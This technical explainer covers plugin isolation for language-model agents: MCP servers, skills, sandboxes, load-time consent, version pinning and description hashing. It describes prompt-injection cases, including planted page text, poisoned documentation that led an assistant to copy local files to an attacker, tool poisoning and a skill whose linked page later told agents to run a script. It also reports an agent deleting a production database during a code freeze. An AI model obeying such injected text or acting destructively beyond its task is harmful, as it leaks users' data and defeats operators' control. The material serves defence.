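# Plugin isolation for language-model agents: sandboxing, loading and tool failure

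## What plugins can reach inside an agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, ordinary code carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Much of what an agent can do comes from plugins, components that third parties write and an operator adds. A plugin may be a function imported into the program, a server that offers operations over a connection, or a skill, which is a bundle of written instructions, often with scripts. Plugin isolation limits what each of these components can do to the machine, the user's data and the rest of the agent. It differs from isolating ordinary software because a plugin brings both code to run and text for the model to read, and either can do harm.

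The host is the application that runs the agent, connects it to plugins and enforces policy. A tool is one operation that a plugin lets the model call. The context is the text the model reads at a given step. The most widely used standard for connecting hosts to separate tool servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its main software development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release post for its current revision, dated 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

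The running example is an invented but ordinary agent that writes release notes for a software product. When a developer gives it a version number, it reads the change log, looks up the tickets the release closes, fetches web pages the changes cite, and drafts the notes in the company's style. Its four plugins are a local file server, a remote web-fetch service, a ticket tool that the developers imported into the agent's own process, and a house-style skill.

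### One tool call, step by step

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a short algorithm. The host waits for an event, such as a message from the user. It builds a system prompt from the agent's stored identity, relevant memories, tool descriptions, skill descriptions and session history, then starts a message list with that prompt and the user's request. The model reads the list and produces output, which the host appends. If the output is a tool call, the host runs the tool, appends the result and returns the list to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or after a maximum number of steps.

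MCP divides this work among three roles, which the maintainers define in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). The host creates clients, which are connectors inside the host application, and each client talks to exactly one server. The server offers the tools. With the message formats in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, a call to the file server in the example runs as follows:

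1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a definition of each tool: a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema for the parameters and, optionally, a schema for the output and annotations about the tool's behaviour.
2. The host copies the definitions into the context, beside those of the other plugins. No tool has run yet, and text from several third parties is already in front of the model.
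3. The model emits the name of a tool, say `read_file`, and a set of arguments, here the path of the change log. This is still only text.
4. The host checks the call against its policy, asks the user for approval if the policy requires it, and has the client send a `tools/call` request.
5. The server runs its own code and returns a result or an error message.
6. The host appends what came back to the context. The model reads it at the next step, and at every later step until the host trims the history.

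Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in its developer documentation that the model receives only a tool's schema and returned result, never its implementation. A tool's description is therefore its author's own account, and the model cannot check it against the code.

The MCP maintainers made separation between servers a design principle. A server should receive only the context it needs, the full conversation should stay with the host, and no server should be able to see into another. A host that follows this principle keeps the full conversation from the file server, but everything the file server returns still enters that conversation, alongside the output of every other plugin.

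### Four forms of plugin

The four plugins in the example take four different forms, and the form settles whose machine runs the code and with what privileges.

An imported function, like the ticket tool, runs inside the host's own process and can use whatever that process can, including the host's memory, its environment variables and the keys it holds for other plugins. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines, loads its native plugins this way. *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), a March advisory in GitLab's public vulnerability database, records that OpenClaw treats these plugins as trusted code. Nothing isolates such a plugin from the host, so the operator either trusts it fully or moves it somewhere else.

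A local server is a separate program on the same machine. In the standard arrangement, which the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of transports calls stdio, the client launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over the server's standard input and output. This separation provides little isolation by default, because the subprocess normally runs under the same user account as the host and can open the same files and contact the same network addresses. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that a malicious server can already execute arbitrary code simply because it is running, and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". Anyone who deploys a server with reduced privileges is responsible for enforcing those limits.

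A remote server, like the web-fetch service, runs on its operator's machines with its operator's privileges, and the host reaches it over HTTP. Its code cannot open a file on the developer's laptop. It receives only what the host sends, which is the arguments of each call and perhaps an access token. The arguments can expose private material, because the model writes them from a context that may contain some, and anyone who holds the token can do whatever it permits. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from accepting tokens that were not issued for them, so the host should not send the company's ticket-system token to the web-fetch service. The operator of a remote server can also replace its code at any time without changing anything on the host's side.

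A skill is mostly text. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), it is a folder with a main instruction file, and the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt at startup. This uses about 100 tokens per skill, according to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*. The main instructions, usually under 5,000 tokens, enter the context only when a task seems to call for them, and any other files only when the model opens them. If the skill includes a script, the model runs it through the command shell and reads only its output. The script has the same privileges as that shell, which vary by product. On Anthropic's API, skills run in a container with no network access, while in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer, so a skill that is fairly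 harmless on the API can be dangerous in Claude Code.

Pirch and colleagues warn that the model decides at run time which tools to call, so one skill can lead to different calls depending on the task, the model and the rest of the context. Someone who reads the house-style skill before installing it can see what it recommends, but can predict less well what the agent will do with it.

| Plugin | Form | What it legitimately needs | What text of its reaches the model |
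|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket tool | Imported function | Read-only queries to one ticket system, with one token | Tool definitions, ticket titles and bodies, error messages |
| File server | Local server | To read the product's repository and write one draft file | Tool definitions, file names and contents, error messages |
| Web-fetch service | Remote server | The address of each public page to fetch; no company files or secrets | Tool definitions, the text of the pages, error messages |
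| House-style skill | Skill | Room in the context for its instructions; a checking script that reads the draft | Name and description always, full instructions when in use, script output |

The first three need at most a small part of the developer's account access, yet by default the ticket tool and the file server get nearly all of it. A less obvious problem, shown in the last column, is that much of the text a plugin delivers comes from people other than its author. Customers write tickets and strangers write web pages, so even a plugin written in good faith can bring their text into the context.

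### Code path and text path

A plugin can affect an agent through its code or its text. On the code path, the running plugin reads and writes files, opens network connections or uses credentials. On the text path, its descriptions, results, error messages or instructions enter the context and change what the model does next. A sandbox acts on the code path by enforcing limits on what a running process can read, write, contact or consume.

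It does little about the text path, because text causes harm through the legitimate privileges of other plugins. Suppose the operator has confined the file server to the repository and the draft file, as the table requires. The web-fetch service returns a page where someone has planted a request for the model to include an internal configuration file in the notes. If the model complies, it uses the file server to read that file from the repository and write its contents to the draft. Both calls are within the limits and no process has escaped its sandbox, but the company still publishes its configuration.

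This has already happened in a case called ContextCrush. *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, Help Net Security's news report on a white paper by the security company Noma, describes a coding assistant that fetched documentation from a poisoned library. Hidden instructions in the documentation led the assistant to read local files and copy them into a GitHub issue the attacker controlled. The design fault was giving one agent untrusted input, access to private data and a channel to the outside. The fix is to remove one of the three or to require human approval before the agent sends anything out. Noma examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills, and found that half of the servers able to communicate externally also had untrusted input and access to private data in the same toolset.

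Better sandboxes have not changed this so far, at least in the four agents that Pirch and colleagues compared. These were OpenClaw and three relatives: IronClaw, built for security; Nanobot, built to be small; and NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a protected environment. NemoClaw had the most complete sandboxing and network filtering, but it shared a weakness with the others. Tools that run one after another use the same context and leave their intermediate results in it, so one tool's output can influence the next. Four agents are a small sample, and the study leaves out hosted coding assistants, whose makers control the environment more tightly. But the weakness comes from the loop itself, because step 6 puts every result in one list, and a host can avoid it only by building that step differently. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool invocation its own limited context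 with explicit inputs and outputs. IsolateGPT, a research design, separates plugins in a similar way.

A host that inspects all the text entering the model's context can still lose its keys to a local server that copies them at startup, before the model has called any tool.

### Malicious, compromised and faulty plugins

Some plugins are malicious from the start, and others become malicious after the operator has approved them. Pirch and colleagues cite the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills for OpenClaw in February 2026. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), describes developers who alter a tool's definition after users have installed it, and attackers who slip changes into an update. According to Noma's white paper, a server whose configuration requests the latest version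 downloads new code whenever the agent loads it, while a skill is usually a static file that changes only when somebody updates it by hand. Even if a skill's own files stay the same, outside material it draws on may change, and Anthropic's documentation cautions that this can make a trustworthy skill unsafe.

The third source of trouble is accidental failure. The MCP security guidance lists bugs in legitimate servers alongside attackers as a cause of irrecoverable data loss, and Pirch and colleagues note that a tool's output can mislead later tools whether the tool is "malicious or just dysfunctional". Help Net Security describes a case with no attacker, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze. The mistake was the agent's, not a plugin's, but a limit on what the agent could do to the database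 would still have helped.

Many protections work whether a plugin is malicious or just buggy. A sandbox that keeps a hostile file server from deleting the repository also stops a buggy one. Other protections cover only specific threats. Checking that the installed code matches what the operator approved will catch a later substitution, but not a bug in the approved code or a plugin that was already malicious when it was approved.

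For all three sources, it helps to distinguish faults from failures. A fault is the cause, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that someone sees from outside. If the finished release notes leave out three tickets, the omission is the failure. The fault may be that the ticket tool reads only the first page of search results, that the house-style skill recommends brevity too strongly, or that a hostile ticket led the model to omit the tickets near it. A fault can also exist long before it causes a failure. The ticket tool with the paging bug gives correct answers until a release closes more tickets than fit on one page.

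### Five boundaries, and the ones that plugins cross

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, offer a map for placing such faults. They surveyed the research on attacks and defences and sorted it by the boundary at which isolation first breaks:

- The user-agent boundary keeps what a user types from gaining the authority of the system's own instructions.
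- The agent-tool boundary lets tools extend what the agent can do without letting their descriptions or outputs take over how it decides.
- The agent-execution boundary lies where the model's decision turns into a real action, and where the system can still check or block it.
- The agent-agent boundary keeps one agent's message from acting as an unverified command to another.
- The system-environment boundary keeps web pages, documents, emails and stored memories in the role of observations.

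Plugins mainly affect the agent-tool, agent-execution and system-environment boundaries. They affect the agent-agent boundary only when a plugin is itself an agent or when agents pass plugin output to each other.

Jing and colleagues give each interface a contract, Γ = (T, A, C, S), for the trust, authority, capability and state that may cross it. A transfer violates isolation only when it exceeds the contract. In a chain of events, the primary boundary is the earliest one violated, and the rest is propagation. For the planted request in the web page, the violation starts at the system-environment boundary if the page's author put it there, but at the agent-tool boundary if the web-fetch service inserted it. The model reads identical text in both cases, but replacing the service prevents the violation only in the second.

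The map of five boundaries fits the text path better than the code path. An imported ticket tool can copy the host's keys when the host loads it, before the model has made any decision or any tool has returned output. This still counts as a violation under the general rule, because the tool has used a capability that its contract does not grant, and the agent-tool boundary is probably the nearest label. But none of the five boundaries separates a host from the code it loads, and any check there has to run before the first step of the loop.

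## Deciding what may run before a plugin is trusted

The load-time boundary is the set of checks a plugin must pass before its code may run or its text may reach the model. A host has to run these checks early because some of the steps between the download and the first tool call run the plugin's code. For a local tool server that arrives as a package, the steps happen in the following order.

| Step | Does it run the plugin's code? | Does it influence the model? |
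|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the files | No, if the host only copies them | No |
| 2. Read the configuration | It should not, but sometimes does | Only if the host passes on text from it |
| 3. Run install scripts and startup hooks | Yes | Only if the host adds their output to the context |
| 4. Start the process | Yes | No |
| 5. Request the tool list | Yes, the server's code writes the reply | Not yet |
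| 6. Copy the descriptions into the context | No | Yes |

Package managers often carry out steps 1 and 3 with a single command, so a developer who meant only to download a plugin may already have run it. A skill has no process to start and no tool list to request, so it goes almost directly from step 2 to step 6. Any scripts in it run later.

The user usually approves a plug-in once, by installing it, and doesn't approve each component separately. Red Hat, in an August 2026 guide to securing plug-ins for Claude Code, points out that a single plug-in can contain scripts, server addresses, skill files and hooks, which are shell commands that run automatically at set moments. A session-start hook runs in every session before the user has typed anything.

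### Importing is already running

To use the ticket tool, the host imports the module that contains it, and importing a Python module runs all its top-level statements. A developer who imports the module just to see which functions it offers has already run those statements with the host's privileges.

A local server has a milder version of the same problem. Only a running process can answer a `tools/list` request.

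A static manifest avoids this. A manifest declares the files, network hosts and secrets a plugin needs, and can also list what the plugin offers. It is static if the host can read it as plain data, such as a JSON file, instead of running a setup script to get the same information. Apache Magpie's *tools/agent-isolation/*, the documentation for a set of secure agent setups, describes a plugin for the agent Goose that works this way. One JSON file names the plugin's skill directories and another registers its hook, so a host or a reviewer can see both before anything runs.

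A manifest, like a tool's description, states only what its author claims. The host has to use a sandbox to limit the plugin to its declared needs, and compare the declared tools with the list the server later returns.

### Configuration that took effect before consent

Coding agents commonly read settings from the project they open, so that a team can share hooks and tool servers. Anyone who can commit to the project can therefore add a plugin to a colleague's agent. To guard against this, agents usually show a trust dialog that asks the developer whether to trust the folder. In 2025 and early 2026, researchers found several ways that Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the developer had answered.

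Donenfeld and Vanunu's *Caught in the Hook* (2026) describes three faults that their team at the security company Check Point reported to Anthropic. In the earliest, from July 2025, a hook ran as soon as the developer chose "Yes, proceed". The developer had consented, but the dialog's wording about executing files "with your permission" suggested that another question would follow. Anthropic reworded the warning, as GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) records.

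The other two did not require the developer to answer the trust dialog. Claude Code had settings that approved a project's MCP servers automatically, and a project could set them for itself. The server's start command then ran while the dialog was still open. Another setting changed the address to which Claude Code sent its requests to the model. Claude Code sent some of these requests before the developer answered the dialog, so a hostile project could collect the developer's API key without running any code on the machine.

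Even a harmless-looking check could run a project's code before the user had trusted the project. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), when Claude Code checked the version number of the package manager Yarn, Yarn loaded the project's own plugins. Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, found the same pattern with the version-control program Git, whose project settings can name programs for Git to run. Anthropic first removed the Git command responsible. Nizry then found that Claude Code still ran five other Git commands before the trust dialog, and that one of them could also start a program specified by the project. Version 2.0.71 fixed this in December 2025.

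In another case, described in OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), Claude Code read its permission mode from the project's settings before deciding whether to show the dialog, so a project could prevent the dialog from appearing.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* discusses three reports of code that ran before the user consented, and gives the same fix for all three, which is to delay parsing and executing the project's configuration until the user accepts. All of this processing has to wait because, in the Git case, removing one dangerous command left the others in place, and it is hard to list every setting of every program that a host might call. Network requests have to wait too, as the stolen API key shows. The code editor Zed applies the rule broadly, holding back a project's settings, MCP servers and language servers until the user trusts the project, although servers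 the user installed globally start as usual.

The same fault can recur in new features. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that the command-line agent of the coding tool Cursor ran a project's setup command before asking the user whether to trust the project. Cursor had fixed a similar fault in 2025, but five months later it released the feature that contained this one. In July 2026 it changed the agent so that the command runs only after the trust prompt.

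Even when a tool waits for approval before running a project's code, the developer may not know what that approval will start. In *TrustFall*, Utevsky tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI in spring 2026. All four started a project's MCP servers once the developer accepted the trust prompt, which defaulted to yes. Gemini CLI's prompt listed the servers by name, Cursor CLI's mentioned MCP in general terms, and the other two did not mention it. Claude Code had previously offered to trust the folder with MCP disabled, but version 2.1 removed that option.

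Anthropic declined the report, reasoning that trusting a folder means consenting to its full configuration. The rule is coherent, and Utevsky does not dispute where it sets the trust boundary, but it relies heavily on a dialog that names none of the programs about to start. Utevsky recommends asking separately about MCP servers, with refusal as the default, and preventing projects from supplying their own approval settings.

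### The dispute over start commands

To connect to a local server, a host needs a start command, meaning the program to run and its arguments. In 2026 the security company OX Security argued that the official MCP software development kits (SDKs) handle these commands unsafely. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the company came to this view while examining GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users define their own local server. Any operating-system command the company's researchers entered ran on the machine hosting the agent. If the command did not start an MCP server, they got an error message, but "the command ran anyway".

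They traced the behaviour through an adapter made by LangChain, a popular agent framework, to the MCP SDK. Cantina's *How Anthropic's MCP stdio model turns configuration into code execution* quotes the code. The Python and TypeScript SDKs both pass a command and its arguments directly to the function that creates a process.

Anthropic called this expected behaviour. It told OX that it saw no valid vulnerability, because the attack needed "explicit user permission for the file change" and the user could refuse.

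A host cannot tell whether a program implements MCP without starting it, so any host that launches local servers will run the command before it can detect that the program is not an MCP server. A failed load can therefore still cause harm. An operator who finds "server failed to start" in a log should assume that the command did whatever it was written to do.

Anthropic's reply fits coding assistants, where a start command usually arrives as an edit to a configuration file on the user's machine. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* acknowledges that nearly all the assistants it tested asked for at least one approval before such an edit, though the user might not know what the edit contained. The exception was the code editor Windsurf, where a hostile web page could get the agent to register a new server and run its command with no further action from the user.

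The reply does not fit web applications. In LangFlow, a tool for building agents, any visitor could obtain a session token and submit a start command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* counts more than 915 LangFlow installations open to the internet. The interface of Letta, a platform for agents with memory, offered only remote servers, but its backend still accepted local start commands. In these products, there is no file change for anyone to approve, and the person supplying the command has no right to the machine that runs it.

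OX's case has weak points too. Its headline figures, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers, measure how widely the SDK has spread, not how many applications pass a stranger's input to it. OX's better evidence is that it ran commands on six live production platforms.

One of its proposed repairs, a list of permitted commands inside the SDK, would also be inadequate if it checked only program names. The products Flowise and Upsonic already permitted only certain programs, but OX got past both restrictions because some of those programs run further commands given to them as arguments. The host has to fix the whole command, including its arguments, and let users choose from a list of servers that the developer has defined in advance. OX and Cantina both suggest this.

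On this evidence, the launch function works as designed and many developers expose it by mistake. An SDK cannot determine whether a command came from a developer or a stranger, so the application has to check. The SDK could still make safe use easier, for instance by blocking free-form commands unless a developer explicitly enables them, as OX proposed. Anthropic probably can no longer decide on such a change alone because, as Tom's Hardware notes, it donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025.

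### What a consent dialog has to show

MCP does have a rule on consent for one common situation. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, wrote the proposal known as SEP-1024, which now has final status. It applies to hosts that let a user install a local server with one click, for example from a link on a web page. Before running any command, the host must show a dialog containing:

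- the exact command, without truncation
- all its arguments and parameters
- a clear warning that the operation may be dangerous.

The host must not proceed unless the user approves by a deliberate action, and the user must be able to cancel. The host must also show the command without truncating it, because a long command can look ordinary for its first eighty characters. Model Context Protocol's current security guidance keeps these requirements and adds recommendations, including a warning that the server will run with the host's own privileges.

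SEP-1024 does not cover servers defined in a project's files, as in the TrustFall cases, or commands submitted to a web application. A host could sensibly apply the same standard to project files. The web application needs a different remedy, because the attacker who submits the command would also be the person approving it in a dialog.

User approval is useful, but it cannot be the only check, because seeing a command does not tell the user what the program will do. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks the user to review the exact definition of a command hook but not the contents of the files the hook refers to. Delimarsky also acknowledges that users may approve malicious commands despite the warning, and people who see many prompts tend to approve most of them.

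### When part of the load fails

Suppose the file server offers five tools and one has an invalid parameter schema. If the error is confined to that tool's definition and the other four work without it, the host can drop the tool, keep the others, and tell the user which one is missing. Rejecting the whole server would be safe, but the user would needlessly lose four working tools. The host should not repair the schema by guessing what was intended, because nobody has approved the repaired version.

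The host should refuse the whole server if the server offers a tool that its manifest does not list, or two tools with the same name, because the host can no longer be sure what the operator approved. The host should also know which tools the task requires. If the file server loses `read_file` but keeps its tool for writing the draft, the model can produce release notes without having read the change log.

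If the sandbox does not start, the host should fail closed, which means refusing an operation when its protection is not working. Apache Magpie's setup for an agent called Pi refuses every shell command when the sandbox cannot start, and its launcher for the agent Goose will not start Goose without the component that confines it. By contrast, Magpie's script for suggesting fixes to sandbox errors exits quietly if it cannot read its input, because losing a suggestion removes no protection.

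Cursor's setup command ran outside the sandbox even when the developer had switched the sandbox on, which left the developer worse off than one who knew there was no sandbox. According to the security company that reported the fault, the command still ran outside the sandbox after the July repair.

Failing closed can make a product unusable, but a host can limit the disruption by blocking fewer functions when something fails. Anthropic originally ran the whole of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, and any startup failure in the machine made the product unusable. It then moved the agent loop outside and kept code execution inside. If the virtual machine fails now, the agent cannot run code there but can still help the user find out why. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside, so the virtual machine no longer confines them.

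A trust check should also fail when no user is present to give approval. Claude Code can't show a trust dialog when it runs on a build server, and Utevsky found that Anthropic's official GitHub Action started a project's MCP servers automatically. A contributor's proposed change could therefore run code in the same environment as the company's deployment keys. On a build server, approval has to come from outside the project, for example from centrally managed settings that the project's files cannot override.

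### A load sequence

A host can put these rules together as a series of states:

1. **Fetched.** The files are on disk, install scripts are off, and nothing has run.
2. **Described.** The host has read the manifest as data. The model has seen none of it.
3. **Approved.** A person, or a policy stored outside the project, has accepted the exact start command and the declared needs.
4. **Matched.** The host has confirmed, by pinning and scanning, that the files are the approved ones.
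5. **Confined.** The sandbox is running and the host has tested it.
6. **Running.** The plugin's code runs for the first time, including any install scripts.
7. **Listed.** The host has received the tool definitions, compared them with the manifest and dropped any malformed ones.
8. **Exposed.** The definitions enter the context and the model may call the tools.

If a check fails, the host stops any process it has started, records the reason and refuses the plugin. An updated plugin starts again at state 1.

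Of the four plugins in the release-notes agent, only the file server passes through the states as written. The ticket tool can follow them only if its developers move it into a separate process, because importing it puts it directly in state 6. The web-fetch service runs on someone else's machines, so the host can approve an address but cannot match files or confine the process. Anthropic advises treating remote tools from outside its reviewed directory as untrusted and trying them on fake data first. The house-style skill reverses part of the order, since its text reaches the model before its checking script runs. The host must therefore approve the text before the skill's name and description enter the system prompt, and confine the script separately when the model calls it.

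| Plugin | What the operator approves | Where its code first runs | If it does not load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket tool | The module, in its own process, with one read-only token | In that process, at state 6 | Stop, because the notes would omit the tickets |
| File server | The full start command, the repository to read and the draft to write | In its sandbox, at state 6 | Stop, because there is no change log to work from |
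| Web-fetch service | The service's address and its operator | On the operator's machines | Continue, and mark the cited pages as unread |
| House-style skill | The instructions and the checking script | In a sandbox, when the model calls the script | Continue, and mark the draft as unchecked for style |

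## Checking that the plugin that runs is the one approved

At state 4 of the load sequence, the host confirms that the files it is about to run are the ones someone approved. Version pinning, content hashing and signing each do part of this job. Developers often use them together, but they prove different things.

### Names, hashes and signatures

With version pinning, the operator's configuration names one release of the file server, say 1.4.2, instead of requesting the latest, so ordinary updates can't arrive unnoticed. However, whoever controls the package's download source may be able to publish different files under the same version number. The file server's dependencies can also change unless the operator pins those too.

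Content hashing ties the approval to the files themselves. A cryptographic hash function H turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of files with the same SHA-256 hash. The host uses it as follows:

1. At approval, it computes h = H(files) over every file in the package, including the file names, and stores h.
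2. Before it starts the plugin, it computes the hash again from the files now on disk.
3. If the result differs from h, it refuses to start the plugin.

A match proves that the files have not changed since approval, but not that they were safe when approved. But if the host downloads h from the same server as the package, an attacker who can replace the package can also replace h, and a match then shows only that the download arrived intact.

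Signing shows who released the files. The publisher computes their hash and signs it with a private key. The host checks the signature with the matching public key, which it must already have from a trusted source. A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed exactly these files. This is useful for updates, because the host can recognise the publisher of a version it has never seen. It does not show that the new version is harmless, and anyone who steals the key can sign anything. Signatures on old releases also remain valid, so the host needs to check the version too, or an attacker could supply an outdated release with a known fault.

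Securitum, a security-testing company, describes a program that loaded unsigned plugins from an open network share, which let an attacker run code on users' machines. The company advises verifying a signature on every plugin before loading it, and protecting the file that lists available updates in the same way.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

Git computes a 40-character hash for each commit (a saved snapshot of a project) from the snapshot's contents and history. A commit hash can therefore serve as both a name and a content hash. Plugin marketplaces for coding agents rely on this when they pin a plugin to the hash of the commit they reviewed.

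In its *Plugin4Shell* disclosure of 17 September 2026, the security company AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit by its hash but never checked that the commit they received matched that hash.

In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) explains that a Git branch can have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash, and that Git prefers the branch when both exist. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use this ambiguity to substitute other code, and Claude Code, Codex or Copilot would still report a clean install at the pinned commit. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit, but a different ambiguity in the next step could put other files on disk.

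One line of code fixes this. After the checkout, the agent compares the current commit with the pinned one and aborts if they differ.

The agent's maker has to add this line, because the agent resolves the name on the user's machine. GitHub answered that its platform already blocks branch names that imitate commit hashes, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers pointed out that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but AIR objects that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI.

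AIR found the fault in May and told the four vendors in June, as Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports. Claude Code fixed it in version 2.1.179 and Codex in version 0.146.0, but Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot by late September. Google is retiring Gemini CLI without a fix and directs its users to a newer agent, Antigravity, which has no such pinning system. Antigravity therefore lacks this fault, but it may not verify plugins in any other way.

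AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeated the faulty checkout. When the marketplace moved a pin to a newly reviewed commit, the substituted code could reach people who had installed the plugin long before. The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository. AIR sells a marketplace of vetted add-ons, so it stands to gain from alarm about plugin security, but it built working demonstrations against all four agents, and two vendors issued patches.

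Comparing commits after the checkout verifies the files only at that moment. An install script, or the plugin itself, can rewrite them later. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend recording a content hash when a skill is scanned and checking the files against it before every run. They note that this breaks skills that update themselves. That is an advantage for an operator who wants to approve each version.

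### How an approval goes out of date

None of these checks helps if the operator accepts new versions without reviewing them. An operator who configures a plugin to always use the latest version is effectively approving every future release in advance.

Techzine's *Checkmarx Jenkins plugin compromised in new supply chain attack* reports that in May 2026 a hacker group put a backdoor into a new release of Checkmarx's plugin for Jenkins, a widely used build server. Checkmarx told users to run only the version from December 2025. An operator who had pinned that version would not have received the backdoor. Anyone who had installed the new release had to replace every secret the build server could access.

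Pinning a plugin also preserves its old bugs, so an operator still has to update it from time to time. The safest way is to send each new version back through the load sequence and store a new hash. The host application needs faster updates, because updating it promptly was the only complete fix for Plugin4Shell.

A plugin can also become malicious under the same name after people have come to trust it, which is known as a rug pull. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned existing skills and later added code that stole credentials. Zenity Labs, which found the clones, counted 1.7 million downloads for one family of them. Outsiders can also take over the original author's repository. AIR says it found 925 skills in active use where this had happened or could happen, and that they affected 134,000 agents. A stored hash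 stops changes like these as long as the host does not accept new versions automatically.

### Remote servers and rewritten descriptions

The web-fetch service runs remotely, so the host has no files to hash, and the encrypted connection shows only that the host has reached the same address as before. A company that approves a remote server is therefore trusting the organisation that runs it. If that is not good enough, the company can run its own pinned copy of the server, provided the code is available.

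The host can still check the text that a remote server supplies. Suppose the web-fetch tool's description says it fetches a public page and returns the text. Months later, the operator adds a request that callers include their current draft "for better results". The next unreleased draft may then go to an outside company, even though nothing on the developer's machine has changed.

Two MCP features that look relevant here help the client keep its tool list up to date without constant requests. A server can notify the client that the list has changed, so that the client requests it again. In the current revision, a server can also set a cache lifetime, which is how long the client may reuse the list before fetching a new one.

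Neither notifications nor lifetimes authenticate a description, because the server sends both. A malicious server can rewrite a description without sending a notification, and the client will receive the new text the next time it requests the list. A notification indicates that something changed but not whether the change is acceptable, and a lifetime can expire when nothing has changed.

The host therefore needs its own record. For each tool *i* it stores

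dᵢ = H(nameᵢ, descriptionᵢ, input schemaᵢ, output schemaᵢ, annotationsᵢ).

The schemas belong in the hash because they contain descriptions of the parameters, which the model also reads. Before hashing, the host puts the definition into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and uniform spacing, so that a harmless change in layout does not raise an alarm. It then compares hashes every time it receives a list, before any of the text enters the context:

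- If a tool's hash matches, the host uses the definition.
- If it differs, the host withholds that tool, shows a person the old and new text side by side, and asks for approval.
- If a tool has no stored hash, the host sends the whole server back through the load sequence.

Any general instructions that the server supplies for the model need the same treatment.

Some servers write the date or the user's name into their descriptions, so the hash changes every session. People who see the same warning every session will soon stop reading it. The host can avoid this by always showing the model its stored copy of the approved description instead of the server's latest one. If the server has changed its parameters, calls will start to fail, but the failures will be visible.

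A matching hash does not show that a tool's description is trustworthy, because the first version may already have contained tool poisoning, meaning instructions to the model planted in a tool's description or output. The server can also change what the tool does without changing its description. The hash cannot cover the tool's results either, since these are meant to vary between calls.

### Skills that fetch instructions from a link

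A skill's effect can change even when its files don't. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a test skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page using Google's design tool Stitch. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company got the skill into a marketplace repository with about 36,000 GitHub stars, then advertised it on Instagram.

The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software kit by following documentation at a web address that AIR controlled. At first the address led to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page so that it told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

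In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found no malicious line in the public file. It contained instructions for the agent to treat the outside documentation as authoritative, install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details. These instructions would be reasonable for a new software kit, and the only thing wrong was the address, which did not belong to Google.

One of the audits, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), dated 2 May, listed external downloads among the skill's properties but still gave it a "Pass". An operator who read only the verdict would have missed the mention of downloads, which was the only useful warning.

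AIR is the only source for the claim that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, and The Hacker News points out that the company was about to launch its own marketplace. The method works whatever the number, because the scanners examined only the submitted files and anyone who controls a linked page can rewrite it.

Many other plugins depend on outside pages. In a September press release announcing its funding and product, AIR (2026) counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that take instructions from outside sources it considers untrusted. Most of those sources may be harmless, but any of them can change without a new review.

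Copying the linked document into the skill fixes this, because the skill's hash then covers the document. If the document has to stay current, the host can store a hash of the approved page and ask for approval again when the page changes. If neither is done, the host should block the address. The same problem can occur within a company. If the house-style skill tells the agent to consult a style guide on the company wiki, everyone who can edit that page can also edit the agent's instructions.

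### Scanning a skill before installing it

A hash can show whether a plugin has changed since it was approved, but someone still has to decide whether to approve it, and scanners can help with that. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), some of the sites that distribute skills scan them automatically and use the results to flag suspicious ones or make them harder to find. *SkillScreen* (2026) proposes scoring a skill's written instructions before anyone uses the skill and sending those with high scores to a human reviewer. This method does not cover harmful behaviour that exists only in the bundled code.

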